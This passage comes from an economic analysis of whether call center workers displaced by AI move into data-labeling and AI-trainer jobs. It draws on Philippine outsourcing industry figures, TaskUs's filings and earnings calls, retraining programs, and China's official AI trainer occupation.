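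Even an up-to-date list would miss most of the people who train AI models as contractors. Employers file unemployment insurance reports for their employees but normally not for independent contractors. A former call center worker who finishes a course and starts grading model answers for a vendor at $40 an hour would have no earnings in the wage records if that were her only income. She would drop out of both Hyman and colleagues' main sample, which includes only people with earnings in every quarter they observed, and Jacobs and Canedy's score, which requires earnings after the program. So even if displaced workers did very well in data work, these studies could hardly detect it.

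For people who do appear, the records usually show only total earnings for each quarter. Most states do not collect job title, workplace or hours worked, although a few have started to, according to *We must diversify our workforce bets*, an article from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Without hours, $5,000 in a quarter could mean a full-time job at low pay or a few well-paid weeks followed by no work.

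Hyman is co-leading a study for the California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* project on whether trainees' next jobs are in occupations or industries that use AI. If the study uses the same kind of wage records, it could cover annotators on a vendor's payroll but not those who work as contractors.

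## The Philippines: call centers and data labeling in one country

In the Philippines, the claim that displaced service workers will move into AI work comes with estimates of both the service jobs AI will remove and the new jobs it will create. A World Bank report, summarized in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025), put the outsourcing industry at about 1.82 million workers, or 3.7% of all Philippine jobs. About 1.6 million of them worked in contact centers, roughly 40% of the global workforce in outsourced customer service. Filipinos also label data online for American AI companies, so a displaced call center agent could try that work from home.

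### The forecast

The outsourcing consultancy Avasant estimated in 2024 that AI could eliminate up to 300,000 Philippine outsourcing jobs within five years. The industry had about 1.7 million workers at the time, so losing 300,000 jobs would shrink it by about 18%. Akshay Khanna, a managing partner at Avasant, said AI could also create up to 100,000 jobs in new roles such as training algorithms or curating data, according to The News International's *The world's call centre capital is gripped by AI fear* (2024), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

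If both figures are right, there would be 100,000 new jobs for 300,000 displaced workers, so the conversion rate could be one third at most. In practice it would be lower, because employers could also hire other people. The Philippines produces about 850,000 graduates a year, according to The Manila Times (2026), and many of them would be plausible candidates for data curation jobs. If displaced workers got a quarter of the new jobs, 25,000 of the 300,000 would find one, a conversion rate of about 8%.

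Both figures are also upper limits ("up to"), and they might not occur together. If AI eliminated 300,000 jobs and created only 30,000, there would be new jobs for at most 10% of the displaced workers, but if it eliminated 100,000 and created as many, there would be enough for all of them. Bloomberg's report doesn't break the 100,000 new jobs down by role, hours or pay, so it is unclear how many would be data work.

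The forecast changed as people repeated it. In Bloomberg's podcast *Humans and AI Bots Blur in the World's Call Center Capital*, from the same month, the host mentioned the possible loss of up to 300,000 contact center jobs but left out the 100,000 new ones. Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry* quotes Emmanuel Lallana, a University of the Philippines fellow, warning of a "net loss" of 300,000 jobs. Avasant's net loss is 200,000.

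Bienvenido Laguesma, then labor secretary, said in June 2024 that AI was already replacing some workers, according to *Filipinos losing jobs to AI, says DOLE chief* in the Philippine Daily Inquirer. In April 2025 he, too, said he expected technologies such as AI to create plenty of jobs, citing the World Economic Forum. But he also said that none of the more than 216,000 vacancies at that year's Labor Day job fairs were AI-related, according to ABS-CBN's *DOLE bats for upskilling to address 'skills mismatch' due to AI*. Vendors recruit online, so job fairs would miss many openings, but a government counting on these jobs might have expected at least a few.

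Years earlier, former trade secretary Ramon Lopez had predicted demand for 800,000 people with "augmented intelligence" skills against 500,000 jobs lost, according to the Philippine News Agency. That is 1.6 new jobs for each one lost, whereas Avasant forecast one for every three lost.

Employers rarely give numbers. Chris Caldwell, chief executive of Concentrix, which has 100,000 workers in the Philippines, told Bloomberg that AI would create data annotation and correction roles suited to many of the industry's workers. Outsource Accelerator reported in June 2026 that Haidee Enriquez, president of the contact center association, named AI trainers among the jobs that "are real and are growing in popularity and in demand," but she did not say how many there are.

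### Headcount since the forecast

The industry has kept growing, but more slowly in 2025. Employment rose by 120,000 in 2024, from 1.7 million to 1.82 million (Malaya Business Insight, *IT-BPM to kickstart govt-approved P740M upskill plan in H2*, 2025), and reached 1.89 million in 2025 (Newsbytes.PH, 2026). The contact center association's own count also shows slower growth (Quiambao, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, 2026).

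| Year | Whole outsourcing industry | Contact centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.82 million | 1.62 million |
| 2025 | 1.89 million | 1.68 million |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 1.96 million | 1.73 million |

Contact centers accounted for about 60,000 of the roughly 70,000 jobs the industry added in 2025. The rest of the industry, including the finance, health care and software work it wants to expand, added only about 10,000. The headcount of 1.68 million includes any AI trainers whom contact centers employ, so it can't show whether there are a few hundred of them or many thousands.

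In July 2026 the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP) cut its 2028 target for industry employment from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* (2026). The lower figure would be a decline from 2025. J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, pointed out in The Straits Times that the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year. The top of the new range requires about 4%, close to the 3.7% growth of 2025. He sees the cut as partly a correction of ambitious expectations and does not think it proves that AI has reduced employment.

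Whether Avasant was wrong depends on what it meant by "lost". If it meant a net loss of 200,000 jobs, about 1.5 million would remain in 2029, and even IBPAP's lowest estimate for 2028 is 350,000 higher. But AI can eliminate some jobs while firms add others, and total employment reflects only the net change. Punongbayan makes this point about the growth figures in general and adds that hiring might have been stronger without automation.

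### What the headcount hides

Christopher Bautista had worked in call centers for nearly two decades and had watched AI take over the first part of customers' calls at his tech support desk. In November 2023, after a client pulled its contract, his employer put him and about 70 others on "floating status", keeping them on the books without work or pay. He quit six months later, still without a new assignment, and took a job in sales.

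Philippine law allows floating status for up to six months. Labor unions told Nearshore Americas that thousands of workers are on it. Wipro put about 400 employees in Cebu on floating status in late 2025 over alleged poor performance. Former employees of TTEC, an American outsourcing company, allege that it put at least 1,500 workers on floating status after the telecommunications company Verizon ended its contract. Neither case is clearly about AI, but both show how a client's decision can leave people without pay or a formal layoff. A worker who gives up waiting, as Bautista did, has resigned, so layoff records would not include him, and any conversion rate based on those records would leave out people the claim is supposed to help.

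Even formal records of job cuts may not show that automation was the cause. A worker whom The Manila Times calls Jose spent more than a decade at a large outsourcing firm that began automating its performance reports around 2022. By 2025 the firm had cut half of his department and recorded the cuts as redundancies. Jose said no company would write "due to AI" on a redundancy filing. During the automation, the firm also stopped hiring from outside and moved staff between departments.

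Paul Quintos, a professor at the University of the Philippines, warned in People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure* that companies may also blame AI for job cuts that weak demand would have caused anyway. Because some employers hide AI's role and others exaggerate it, anecdotes can't establish how many jobs were lost to AI.

Jose's hiring freeze would hurt beginners most, as in the American payroll data. No one has published Philippine outsourcing employment by age, so it is unknown whether this pattern holds across the industry. Punongbayan wants policymakers to watch new entrants in particular, and worries that if AI takes over the simple tasks recruits learn on, firms will demand experienced workers while weakening the on-the-job training that produces them.

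### Which jobs are exposed

The most detailed study of exposure is an International Monetary Fund working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025). Cucio and Hennig scored each occupation on exposure and complementarity, then applied the scores to the October 2022 labor force survey, which includes about 80,000 employed people. The exposure score measures how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. The complementarity score uses the skills an occupation requires and its social context to estimate how far its workers are shielded from replacement. They count an occupation as at risk if its exposure is above the median and its complementarity is below the median.

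About a third of workers in the Philippines are highly exposed to AI. For 61% of those, AI is more likely to help than to replace them, which leaves 14% of the workforce at risk. Outsourcing has the highest proportion of at-risk jobs of any sector, but it employs only about 3% of the workforce, so it can account for at most about a fifth of all at-risk jobs. A retraining plan limited to outsourcing would miss most at-risk workers.

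The scores describe occupations as they were before ChatGPT came out and can't predict how many employers will cut jobs or when. The Manila Times cites the same paper's caveat that firms adopting automation have tended to hire workers rather than lay them off.

The study is more useful for showing who is exposed. College-educated, young, urban, female and well-paid service workers score highest on exposure. Basic labeling may be an opportunity for someone without formal work, but it would probably be a step down for a well-paid graduate in a Manila office.

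### Whether cheaper service creates more work

Some in the industry think AI will increase the number of call center jobs. If AI makes each agent more productive, service becomes cheaper, and clients may buy more of it. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, takes this view in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, saying that technology "supposed to shrink the industry is fueling its expansion."

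For employment to grow, clients' demand has to rise by more than productivity does. In a 2025 study that Punongbayan cites, AI assistance raised the number of customer issues that support workers resolved per hour by 15%. If a firm with that gain passes the whole saving on to clients, its price per issue falls by about 13% (1 / 1.15 = 0.87), and clients have to buy at least 15% more for the firm to keep all its agents. That is possible when AI assists the agent. If a chatbot resolves half of all issues without an agent, demand has to double to keep the same number of agents.

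Demand appears to have grown faster than jobs in 2025. Contact center revenue rose by 6.9% and employment by about 4%, so revenue per worker rose by about 3%, though some of that may reflect higher prices. Nearshore Americas attributes the industry-wide gap partly to automation and partly to clients increasingly paying for results instead of hours. Under such contracts, the outsourcing firm keeps any savings from using fewer people, and the client may never get the lower price that the argument depends on.

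Another explanation for the growth is that work is moving in from other countries. Dominic Ligot, IBPAP's head of AI and research, argued in BusinessWorld's *Jobs lost to AI overseas could mean more work for PHL* that job cuts in Western countries help outsourcing to India and the Philippines. This fits the global data better than Slok's explanation. Revelio Labs finds that call center employment is falling worldwide, so a country that is still hiring is probably taking a larger share.

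That growth has limits. Punongbayan notes that a bill in Congress and proposals from US regulators to bring call centers home could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines even before any rule takes effect. AI may also erode the country's language advantage. Bloomberg's Saritha Rai said on the podcast that accent-changing software could let outsourcing firms set up in cheaper places such as Ghana.

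PV Kannan, who runs a contact center company with 5,000 workers in the Philippines, told Bloomberg he was sure the changing role of agents meant fewer jobs, and that "half the players are in denial." Punongbayan thinks AI can bring the industry new work, but that employment may not keep pace.

### Labeling data on Remotasks

The best-documented data work in the Philippines took place on Remotasks, a platform owned by the annotation vendor Scale AI. The Washington Post's *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'* (2023) describes thousands of young people in the southern city of Cagayan de Oro labeling data in internet cafes, in crowded offices and at home. Former employees told the Post that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on the platform. That is about 3% of the 300,000 jobs in Avasant's forecast, and probably few of the 10,000 worked full time.

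The Post interviewed 36 current and former freelance workers, as the Columbia Journalism Review notes, and found that pay was often below the minimum wage. Payments routinely came late or not at all, and workers had few ways to complain. Charisse, 23, told the Post that she spent four hours on a task meant to earn her $2 and received 30 cents. That is 7.5 cents an hour instead of the promised 50 cents, though other tasks may have paid better. The South China Morning Post's *How AI development fostered a digital 'sweatshop'* raises similar concerns about pay and training, and follows a 26-year-old Remotasks worker in the same city who works from a windowless room in a slum.

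The Post's article also gives an informal government estimate that more than 2 million Filipinos were doing this type of online work, which would have been more than the whole outsourcing industry employed. That figure is almost certainly a poor measure of the number of jobs, because totals that include occasional workers can far exceed what labor force data imply, as Datta and colleagues found for the Philippines.

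Less is known about what has happened since 2023. Scale AI also owns Outlier, a platform that recruits people to train AI models. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people rent out verified accounts on such platforms and split the earnings with whoever does the work. One seller offered Outlier accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. If the offer was genuine, some Filipinos have access to Outlier, but counting Philippine accounts would not be a reliable way to count Filipino workers, because the person using an account may live in another country.

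### Pay and contracts compared

Call center agents are employees, so they must legally be paid at least the minimum wage. Many of the Remotasks workers in the Post's report earned less than that. On the 2023 evidence, an agent who moved to the platform could expect to earn less per week than the lowest-paid agent in a law-abiding call center, even working the same hours.

Industry revenue also limits what agents can earn on average. Contact centers took in $33.9 billion in 2025 with 1.68 million workers, or about $390 per worker per week, which has to cover rent, equipment and profit as well as wages. At $15 an hour, a common rate for AI trainers in Deel's worldwide data, a Filipino would earn the same $390 in 26 paid hours. A few better-paid Philippine trainers could therefore earn more than they would in a call center. The overall benefit depends on how many people can get onto such projects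 and for how long, and the trade in borrowed accounts suggests that access is scarce.

Rai described call center jobs as paying well enough for people to buy a home or a car. But in *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026), workers in Davao City, in the south, complained of low wages and demanding shifts, though they also said AI helped them respond faster and manage heavy workloads. Agents who serve American customers often work through the night. Online data work has an advantage here because people can do it from home and sometimes choose their hours.

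Employees also have legal protections that freelancers on a platform generally lack, such as social insurance and a mandatory extra month's pay each year. Those protections are limited, since an employee on floating status can go half a year without wages. But an agent who loses a client may get another assignment, while a freelancer whose project ends has no employer obliged to look for one.

Some data work comes with an employment contract. TaskUs, for example, sells both customer support and AI data work, so an agent could in principle move between them without changing employer. The comparison above applies to freelance platform work, which anyone with a computer can start.

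### Who has made the move

There is no reliable count of Filipinos who have moved from call centers to data work, and current official statistics can't produce one. At a late 2026 forum that the labor department's research institute helped organize, the economist Alexis Antoniades said the country needs data on where people work and what tasks they do, as well as their employment status. He named image and video annotators among the workers the statistics should identify (Newsbytes.PH, *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist*, 2026).

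Very few accounts of individual displaced workers cover what they did next. Bautista went from tech support to sales. Ethel de Borja, a freelance writer whose clients switched to AI, was retraining in digital marketing when The Manila Times described her case. Neither took up data work. Two cases are too few to estimate how often displaced workers move into data work, but many executives predict such moves, and one might expect them to have given an example by now.

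Jack Madrid, IBPAP's president, told People Matters that companies have moved many of the employees affected by automation into other roles. He did not say what those roles were, but some could involve checking or correcting AI output.

In one case the data work came before the displacement. A content writer whom People Matters calls Lisa edited AI-generated text as part of her outsourcing job, and her corrections helped train the system to copy the company's style. The outsourcing company laid her off eight months after she joined, one month before she was due to become permanent. "We trained the AI that displaced us," she said. Her data work ended once the system had learned the style, which fits Foody's description of such work as a fixed cost.

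### The plan to retrain 340,000 workers

In August 2024, Rai said on the Bloomberg podcast that the government had not set aside real money for retraining. In 2025 the industry secured 740 million pesos (about $13 million) in government funding for it. According to BusinessWorld (2025), 500 million came from TESDA, the government's technical training agency, and 240 million from the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT). Malaya Business Insight reported that the goal is to train 340,000 people over three years. *Marcos OKs funding for upskilling BPO workers* (Flores, 2025) gives the figure as 340,000 a year, but that would mean retraining more than half of the industry by 2028, and the industry itself announced the goal as a three-year total.

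The first year's funding is less than 2,200 pesos, or under $40, for each of the 340,000. American training vouchers average about $2,500 per person. Training costs less in the Philippines, and employers contribute, but $40 is unlikely to pay for more than a short course. After announcing that 20 companies had committed to train 75,273 people, Enriquez said the aim was to use up the money and "show that it is not enough."

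The plan covers the industry's current employees, college students and "near-hires", applicants who fall just short of what employers require, but it does not target displaced workers. Near-hires are a large group. IBPAP's head of talent development said perhaps 10% to 15% of graduates are employable in the industry, though she called the figure anecdotal. The program therefore serves partly to fill ordinary call center vacancies.

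Most of the teaching is about using AI. In SunStar's *CCAP urges industry to tap gov't upskilling program* (2025), Enriquez says that the courses mainly target digital skills and that the industry wants to make new technologies easier for its agents to use. Nearshore Americas reports a shift from communication training to AI applications and data analytics. IBPAP's list of programs, *Talent Initiatives*, describes the DICT courses as preparation for "medium- to high-complexity roles" and names no course in data labeling. Outsource Accelerator reports that the contact center association has partnered with TESDA to prepare people for AI and data roles. Those roles might include annotation, but on the whole the government is training people to remain in outsourcing and do more difficult work there. That choice is reasonable because basic annotation requires little training.

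Few results are available so far. Kashiwabara (2026), a researcher at Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, summarized what was known in March 2026 in a Japanese-language brief on the industry's growth strategy. Under the TESDA scheme, two contact center companies had trained near-hires in 2025, and 24 firms had submitted more than 100 programs by the end of the year. The project for retraining existing employees, run with DICT, was still setting up its organization and had a budget of 740 million pesos for 2026. Kashiwabara also found that TESDA takes seven to ten years to create or revise a certificate. At that pace, a certificate for AI trainers begun in 2026 would be ready in 2033 at the earliest, well after Avasant's five years end.

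TESDA expects about 100,000 people across all industries to train with employers in 2026. Its head said that 85% to 95% of those who train this way are employable, according to PTV News' *TESDA champions upskilling initiatives, reforms in education sector*. Companies choose the trainees and design the courses around their own vacancies, so a high rate is to be expected. The rate doesn't show what the training added, because there is no comparison group like the one Hyman and colleagues used in the United States. Access is also a concern, since the share of poor and disadvantaged people among TESDA's scholars fell between 2018 and 2022, according to a study described in PIDS's *TESDA scholarships boost employability but leave many poor behind*.

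Punongbayan thinks the government should first answer the question "upskill into what?" He would judge the training by how many people get jobs, how long they keep them and what they earn. The figures available so far are counts of trainees, programs and pesos. Leandro Aguirre, a DICT official, conceded to People Matters that "the Philippines is a bit behind" and needs to double its efforts.

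## TaskUs: a company that sells both customer support and AI data work

If call center workers move into data work at all, they probably do so inside a company that sells both services. It already employs the agents and has a reason to keep the good ones when a support contract ends. It could move them to annotation projects without their having to apply for a new job or lose pay in between.

TaskUs is an outsourcing company based in New Braunfels, Texas. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it had about 65,500 staff in 13 countries at the end of 2025. It has three lines of business: customer support ("Digital Customer Experience"), content moderation ("Trust and Safety") and AI Services. Of its roughly 200 clients, 73 buy from more than one line, so some agents could change lines and still work for the same client.

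### What the three lines do

Customer support brought in 56% of TaskUs's revenue in 2025. Much of the work happens in chats, text messages and social media, and only 21% of support revenue came from phone calls alone. This business also includes outbound sales calls and advice to clients on installing AI agents. TaskUs warns investors that automation puts its simplest support work at risk.

TaskUs's moderation business brought in 26% of its revenue. Moderators check posts and advertisements against a platform's rules, while other staff in the business verify identities and investigate fraud. TaskUs acknowledges that people who regularly see violent or abusive material are more likely to develop mental health problems and to resign. Some moderators might welcome a move to labeling street scenes, even at the same pay.

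AI Services, the remaining 18%, includes annotating images, video, audio, text and readings from sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Staff also collect new data, grade language models' answers and try to get models to produce harmful output. For some of this work, TaskUs offers people who know biology, chemistry, coding or mathematics.

The fastest-growing part of AI Services is work for robotics and autonomous vehicle companies, which chief executive Bryce Maddock described to investors in May 2026, according to The Motley Fool's *TaskUs (TASK) Q1 2026 Earnings Transcript* (2026). For robotics companies, TaskUs records tasks from the point of view of the person doing them, so that robots can learn by imitation. For autonomous vehicle companies, it collects data, maps streets, remotely helps vehicles in conditions they can't handle, and responds to roadside emergencies.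 Maddock expected revenue from these clients to more than triple in 2026.

Not all of this is data work. A remote assistant's decisions can become training data, but her main task is to get a car moving again. That is closer to a call center agent's job than annotation is, since she has to solve a problem while someone waits, so it might be one of the easier moves for an agent. The person who drives out to a stalled vehicle does a different job altogether, although TaskUs books the revenue under AI Services.

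### Growth by line

AI Services grew from 14% of revenue in 2024 to 18% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it brought in $61.9 million of TaskUs's $306.3 million in revenue, about 20%, and accounted for more than half of the company's growth over the year. But the growth rate has been falling. The figures below come from TaskUs's quarterly results for the third quarter of 2025 (TaskUs), the fourth (TaskUs (2026)) and the second quarter of 2026 (TaskUs (2026)), and from the May call. Growth is measured against the same quarter a year earlier.

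| Quarter | Total revenue | AI Services growth | Moderation growth | Staff at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $298.7 million | more than 60% | nearly 20% | 63,800 |
| Q4 2025 | $313.0 million | 45.9% | 18.2% | 65,500 |
| Q1 2026 | $306.3 million | 36.1% | 4.7% | 64,400 |
| Q2 2026 | $308.9 million | 25.8% | about −12% (estimate) | 63,200 |

Customer support grew by 5.4% in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.4% in the second. Moderation revenue fell from an estimated $76 million in the second quarter of 2025 to an estimated $67 million a year later. This assumes that each line had the same share of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 as in 2025 as a whole. The $67 million is what remains of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 after subtracting about $67 million for AI Services and about $175 million for customer support. Maddock had told investors in May to expect a decline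 in moderation because the largest client was automating the work.

In November, TaskUs (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $314.7 million, up 5.4% from a year earlier. It had forecast no more than $302 million.

TaskUs's staff numbers have not followed its revenue. The company described the loss of 1,100 staff in the first quarter as seasonal, which is plausible because the fourth quarter includes the holiday rush. That explanation fits less well with the loss of another 1,200 in the second quarter, when revenue rose slightly. By June 2026 TaskUs had 600 fewer staff than nine months earlier and 3% more revenue. Automation could produce this pattern, but so could a shift toward work that clients pay more for.

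### How many people work in AI Services

TaskUs reports revenue by service line and staff by country, so the number of people in AI Services has to be estimated. The simplest estimate assumes that every worker brings in the same revenue. AI Services, with 20% of revenue, would then have 20% of the 64,400 staff, or about 13,000 people. By the same reasoning, its 36% revenue growth would mean about 3,500 more jobs than a year earlier.

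Figures in the annual report make it possible to test the assumption, at least between countries.

| Location | Share of 2025 revenue | Staff at end of 2025 | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 54% | 38,100 | $16,800 |
| India | 13% | 15,900 | $9,700 |
| United States | 11% | 2,000 | $65,000 |
| Other countries | 22% | 9,500 | $27,400 |
| Total | 100% | 65,500 | $18,100 |

The assumption is badly wrong because a worker in the United States brings in nearly four times as much revenue as one in the Philippines and nearly seven times as much as one in India. The number of people in AI Services therefore depends on where they work, and Maddock said that demand for the line is disproportionately for work done in the United States. If American staff earned 40% of AI Services revenue, compared with 13% of the whole company's revenue in that quarter, the estimate would drop to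 about 10,500. If all the company's revenue from American staff came from AI Services, it would drop to about 7,800. The original estimate could also be too low. If half of AI Services revenue came from India, where low-cost annotation might go, the line would employ about 19,000 people.

Freelancers lower the estimate further because they bring in revenue but don't count as staff. TaskUs runs a platform called TaskVerse, where freelancers around the world do transcription, image annotation and data collection. If they brought in a fifth of AI Services revenue, the original 13,000 would shrink to about 10,400 employees. The headcount also includes people in human resources and IT, so some of those 10,400 would not do data work. A rough guess of 10,000 therefore seems better than 13,000.

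Even the larger number is small next to the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employs 1.89 million people. If AI Services staff were spread across countries like everyone else at TaskUs, about 7,500 of the 13,000 would be in the Philippines. Avasant's forecast of up to 100,000 new AI roles would amount to about 5% of the industry's workforce, and TaskUs already gets 20% of its revenue from AI Services. The forecast would seem plausible if other outsourcing companies came to resemble TaskUs, but most probably won't, because TaskUs has long sold to technology companies, including those that build AI models and autonomous vehicles.

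### Why growth does not show that people moved

If AI Services did add 3,500 jobs in a year, TaskUs's published revenue and headcount would be the same whether it filled them with its own support agents or with outside hires.

Hiring from outside would be normal for TaskUs. In 2025, 26.6% of employees who had been with the company for more than 180 days left voluntarily. If that rate applied to the whole workforce, about 17,000 people would resign each year, and TaskUs would have to recruit several times as many people as AI Services needs just to stay the same size. This turnover also lets it shrink without dismissing many people. Its workforce fell by 2,300 in the first half of 2026, which equals about seven weeks of resignations.

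TaskUs reported $943,000 of severance in the second quarter of 2026, up from $156,000 a year earlier, for restructuring what it calls "support roles". These are probably internal jobs in departments such as human resources, since Maddock said that an AI system now resolves about half of the staff's general HR questions. Headcount fell by 1,200, and even if the severance had been spread across that many people, each would have received less than $800. TaskUs therefore probably made most of the reduction by not replacing people who left.

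It is also unclear how many support agents at TaskUs needed a new job. Revenue from customer support is still growing, and a growing business usually displaces few people, but agents can still lose work if software takes over part of it. On the May call, Maddock said TaskUs had installed AI agents for a streaming service to diagnose account and playback problems, which allowed the human staff to concentrate on sales and on keeping subscribers. He described a move from support to sales, which many call center workers also made before chatbots, according to the American survey data.

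TaskUs currently resells AI agents made by two other companies, Decagon and Regal, at a markup. Maddock hopes to charge a single price for each resolved case, whether software or a person resolves it. TaskUs would then save the cost of a human agent on every case the software handles alone.

### What TaskUs discloses about moving staff

TaskUs does not set out a redeployment policy in its annual report, but it warns investors that when a client ends a contract, it may have more "unassigned employees" than it expected, and that they reduce its profits until it can "reallocate our headcount". It also mentions the cost of severance. So the company reassigns people after losing a contract, and has a financial motive to do it quickly. The quickest reassignment for a support agent is normally another support contract, because she needs no new skills for it.

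More than 53,000 people have enrolled in the Academy, TaskUs's voluntary career program, since it began. The program covers 14 career paths, and TaskUs also offers a certificate course called "AI for Beginners". About 2,200 people who had enrolled in the Academy won promotions in 2025, equal to about 3% of the workforce. But a promotion, for example from agent to team leader, could easily happen within customer support. Testing the claim would require knowing how many people left support or moderation for AI Services, which the promotion figure doesn't show.

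Moving to AI Services might also mean giving up employment for freelance work. TaskUs uses both employees and freelancers for data work, so it can choose freelancers whenever a project is short or needs an unusual language. An agent whose contract ended could find annotation work available only on TaskVerse, where hours are flexible but not guaranteed to be sufficient. Maddock presents the mix of employees and freelancers as a strength, especially for autonomous vehicles, and it probably is one for clients. But for a displaced agent, it weakens the main advantage of having one employer that does both support and data work.

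### From moderation to AI Services

The best evidence of conversion at TaskUs concerns moderators. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the company's largest client and provided 26% of its revenue in 2025. Maddock said that Meta plans to automate large parts of the work that outside vendors now do. He also said that some moderation revenue is moving to AI Services, because the moderation models need continual testing and must be updated whenever policy changes.

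The claim here is much like what Foody, the Mercor executive, imagines for customer support. A moderator who has spent two years applying a platform's rules on harassment should be good at spotting a model that misapplies them. But Maddock described a shift of revenue, which doesn't show whether moderators changed jobs. The same moderator might have moved to a new team, or a new recruit might have taken the work. Some people may even have kept the same tasks while TaskUs began to book the revenue under another heading. Maddock also said that most of the fall in moderation revenue is due to automation, so the work that moved can only be a fraction of the work that disappeared.

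Whether AI Services could absorb all the displaced moderators depends on where its new jobs are. On the estimates above, moderation brought in about $9 million less in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while AI Services brought in about $14 million more. At the company's average revenue per worker, that would amount to about 2,100 jobs lost in moderation and 3,000 gained in AI Services. But if all the growth in AI Services were in the United States, where a worker brings in $65,000 a year, it would amount to only about 840 jobs, or four for every ten that moderation lost. Very few moderators could take them, since only about 3% of TaskUs staff live there.

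The truth must lie between these extremes, both of which rest on an estimate of moderation revenue. Location matters more here than the growth rate, because a moderator in Manila can test a model for Meta from her current office but can't attend to a stalled robot taxi in an American city.

### How long the work might last

Moderation is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants a career in AI Services. It was growing by nearly 20% a year in the third quarter of 2025 and was probably shrinking by the second quarter of 2026. Few workers could retrain that quickly, or would have known they needed to.

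Maddock compares AI Services to content moderation. When moderation was new, he said, clients wanted it done close to home, and TaskUs later moved much of it to cheaper countries. He expects part of AI Services to follow, which would benefit TaskUs because its margins are higher abroad. This would ease the location problem by putting more of the jobs in the Philippines and India. But moderation was automated after it was offshored, and the same might happen to AI Services.

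Some of the work will stay in the United States because clients sometimes want data collected and annotated by people who understand the local culture, and vehicles need help on the streets where they drive.

The tasks in a business line can also change while its revenue grows. Five to seven years ago, Maddock said, autonomous vehicle companies mostly needed people to collect and annotate data. Now they need people to run live operations, remotely and in the field. He thinks robotics is roughly where autonomous vehicles were five years ago, so it should need plenty of annotators for a while. If robotics follows the same course, those annotators will eventually have to become operators or find other work.

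TaskUs's client contracts typically run for one to three years, and some let the client leave early with notice. This is a risk for staff, although TaskUs has to find them another project or bear the cost, at least for a time. A company that won annotation work and then the operations work that replaced it could keep some of the same people if both were in the same country.

### Pay

Revenue per worker, which limits average pay, is about $320 a week at TaskUs in the Philippines, compared with about $390 across the country's contact centers. Company-wide, the cost of delivering services was about $11,200 per worker in 2025, or $216 a week, and wages are only part of that. These averages don't show whether an annotator at TaskUs earns more than a support agent in the same building. Clients may well pay more for data work, but TaskUs decides how much of the difference goes to the worker.

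An employee who moves from support to AI Services on the same wage at least keeps her regular hours, but in the Philippines inflation may reduce what that wage buys. TaskUs gave its annual raise in April 2026, and Maddock told investors in May that inflation there had reached 7.2%. A raise smaller than that leaves workers able to buy less than they could a year earlier.

The best-paid data work has mostly gone to other companies. Maddock said some had built businesses worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more by recruiting experts to answer questions for model developers, as Mercor does. He said TaskUs "did okay" at this but less well than he had hoped, and that it wasn't the company's core business. He thinks robotics suits its skills better. Robotics work could help former support agents, since filming a household task or labeling the result presumably requires no degree, though work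 that many people can do rarely pays well.

### TP and Concentrix

TP, formerly Teleperformance, and Concentrix are much larger outsourcing companies than TaskUs, and what happens to their staff matters more for the claim. TP plans large savings through AI and other cost cuts. In Teleperformance's *Q3 2026 Revenue* (2026), published in November, TP revised its revenue outlook for the year because of industry conditions but kept its targets for profit margin and cash flow. A company has to cut costs to keep its margin steady when revenue disappoints, and an outsourcing company's largest cost is its staff, so they bear much of the risk of a weak year.

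Concentrix has made the more hopeful forecast, with its chief executive predicting annotation and correction roles for many of the industry's workers. If it did as much data work as TaskUs in proportion to its size, with the same mix of countries, about 20,000 of its 100,000 Philippine workers would be in such roles. A single employer would then account for a fifth of Avasant's 100,000 new jobs. Concentrix could count a group that large, and the number who used to answer customers' calls would be better evidence than any forecast.

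## China's official "AI trainer" occupation

If customer service workers have become AI trainers in large numbers anywhere, China is a likely place. In early 2020 the government recognized "artificial intelligence trainer" (人工智能训练师) as one of 16 new occupations (Xinhua, *China unveils 16 new professions*, 2020). The Hangzhou government credited the e-commerce company Alibaba with getting the job recognized, and wrote that Alibaba had already trained more than 200,000 people for it (*'Artificial intelligence trainer' approved to be new occupation*, 2020).

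Alibaba's platforms had millions of active sellers by 2019, and growing demand for customer service pushed the company toward chatbots, according to Harvard D3's *AI chatbot behind Alibaba's $38 billion Single's Day sales miracle*. A shop's chatbot isn't much use until someone enters the shop's products and policies, so many of the 200,000 people trained were probably shop staff who learned to maintain a bot alongside their other work. The figure doesn't show how many were employed as trainers or how many had worked in customer service before.

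### One title for very different jobs

Officially, an AI trainer uses "intelligent training software" to manage databases, set algorithm parameters, design how people interact with an AI product and track its performance. Guanhai (2024), a news outlet in Qingdao, explains that the occupation has five skill levels and that people at the lowest two, levels 5 and 4, are data annotators. Algorithm testers, who set parameters and track performance, are senior workers (level 3).

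In practice, the official title covers as wide a range of jobs as the informal one. *AI a smart career for migrant workers* (China Daily, 2020) describes Gong Fei, a former construction worker who sorted hundreds of pictures a day into two categories in Guizhou, a poor inland province. *有大厂开出月薪4万元 AI训练师到底是干什么的？* (Han, 2026) describes Lu Zongyue, a mathematics graduate of the University of California, Irvine, who trains models in Hangzhou to recognize diseased bone marrow cells. A call center agent could easily move into Gong's job, but not Lu's.

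The official description of the job seems to be moving toward Lu's version. The organizers of Shenzhen's 2026 skills contest for AI trainers define the job as covering an AI product's whole life cycle, and expect contestants to program in Python, train image recognition models and build AI agents. In August 2026, the labor ministry published a draft standard for the occupation, along with 122 others, and asked for comments.

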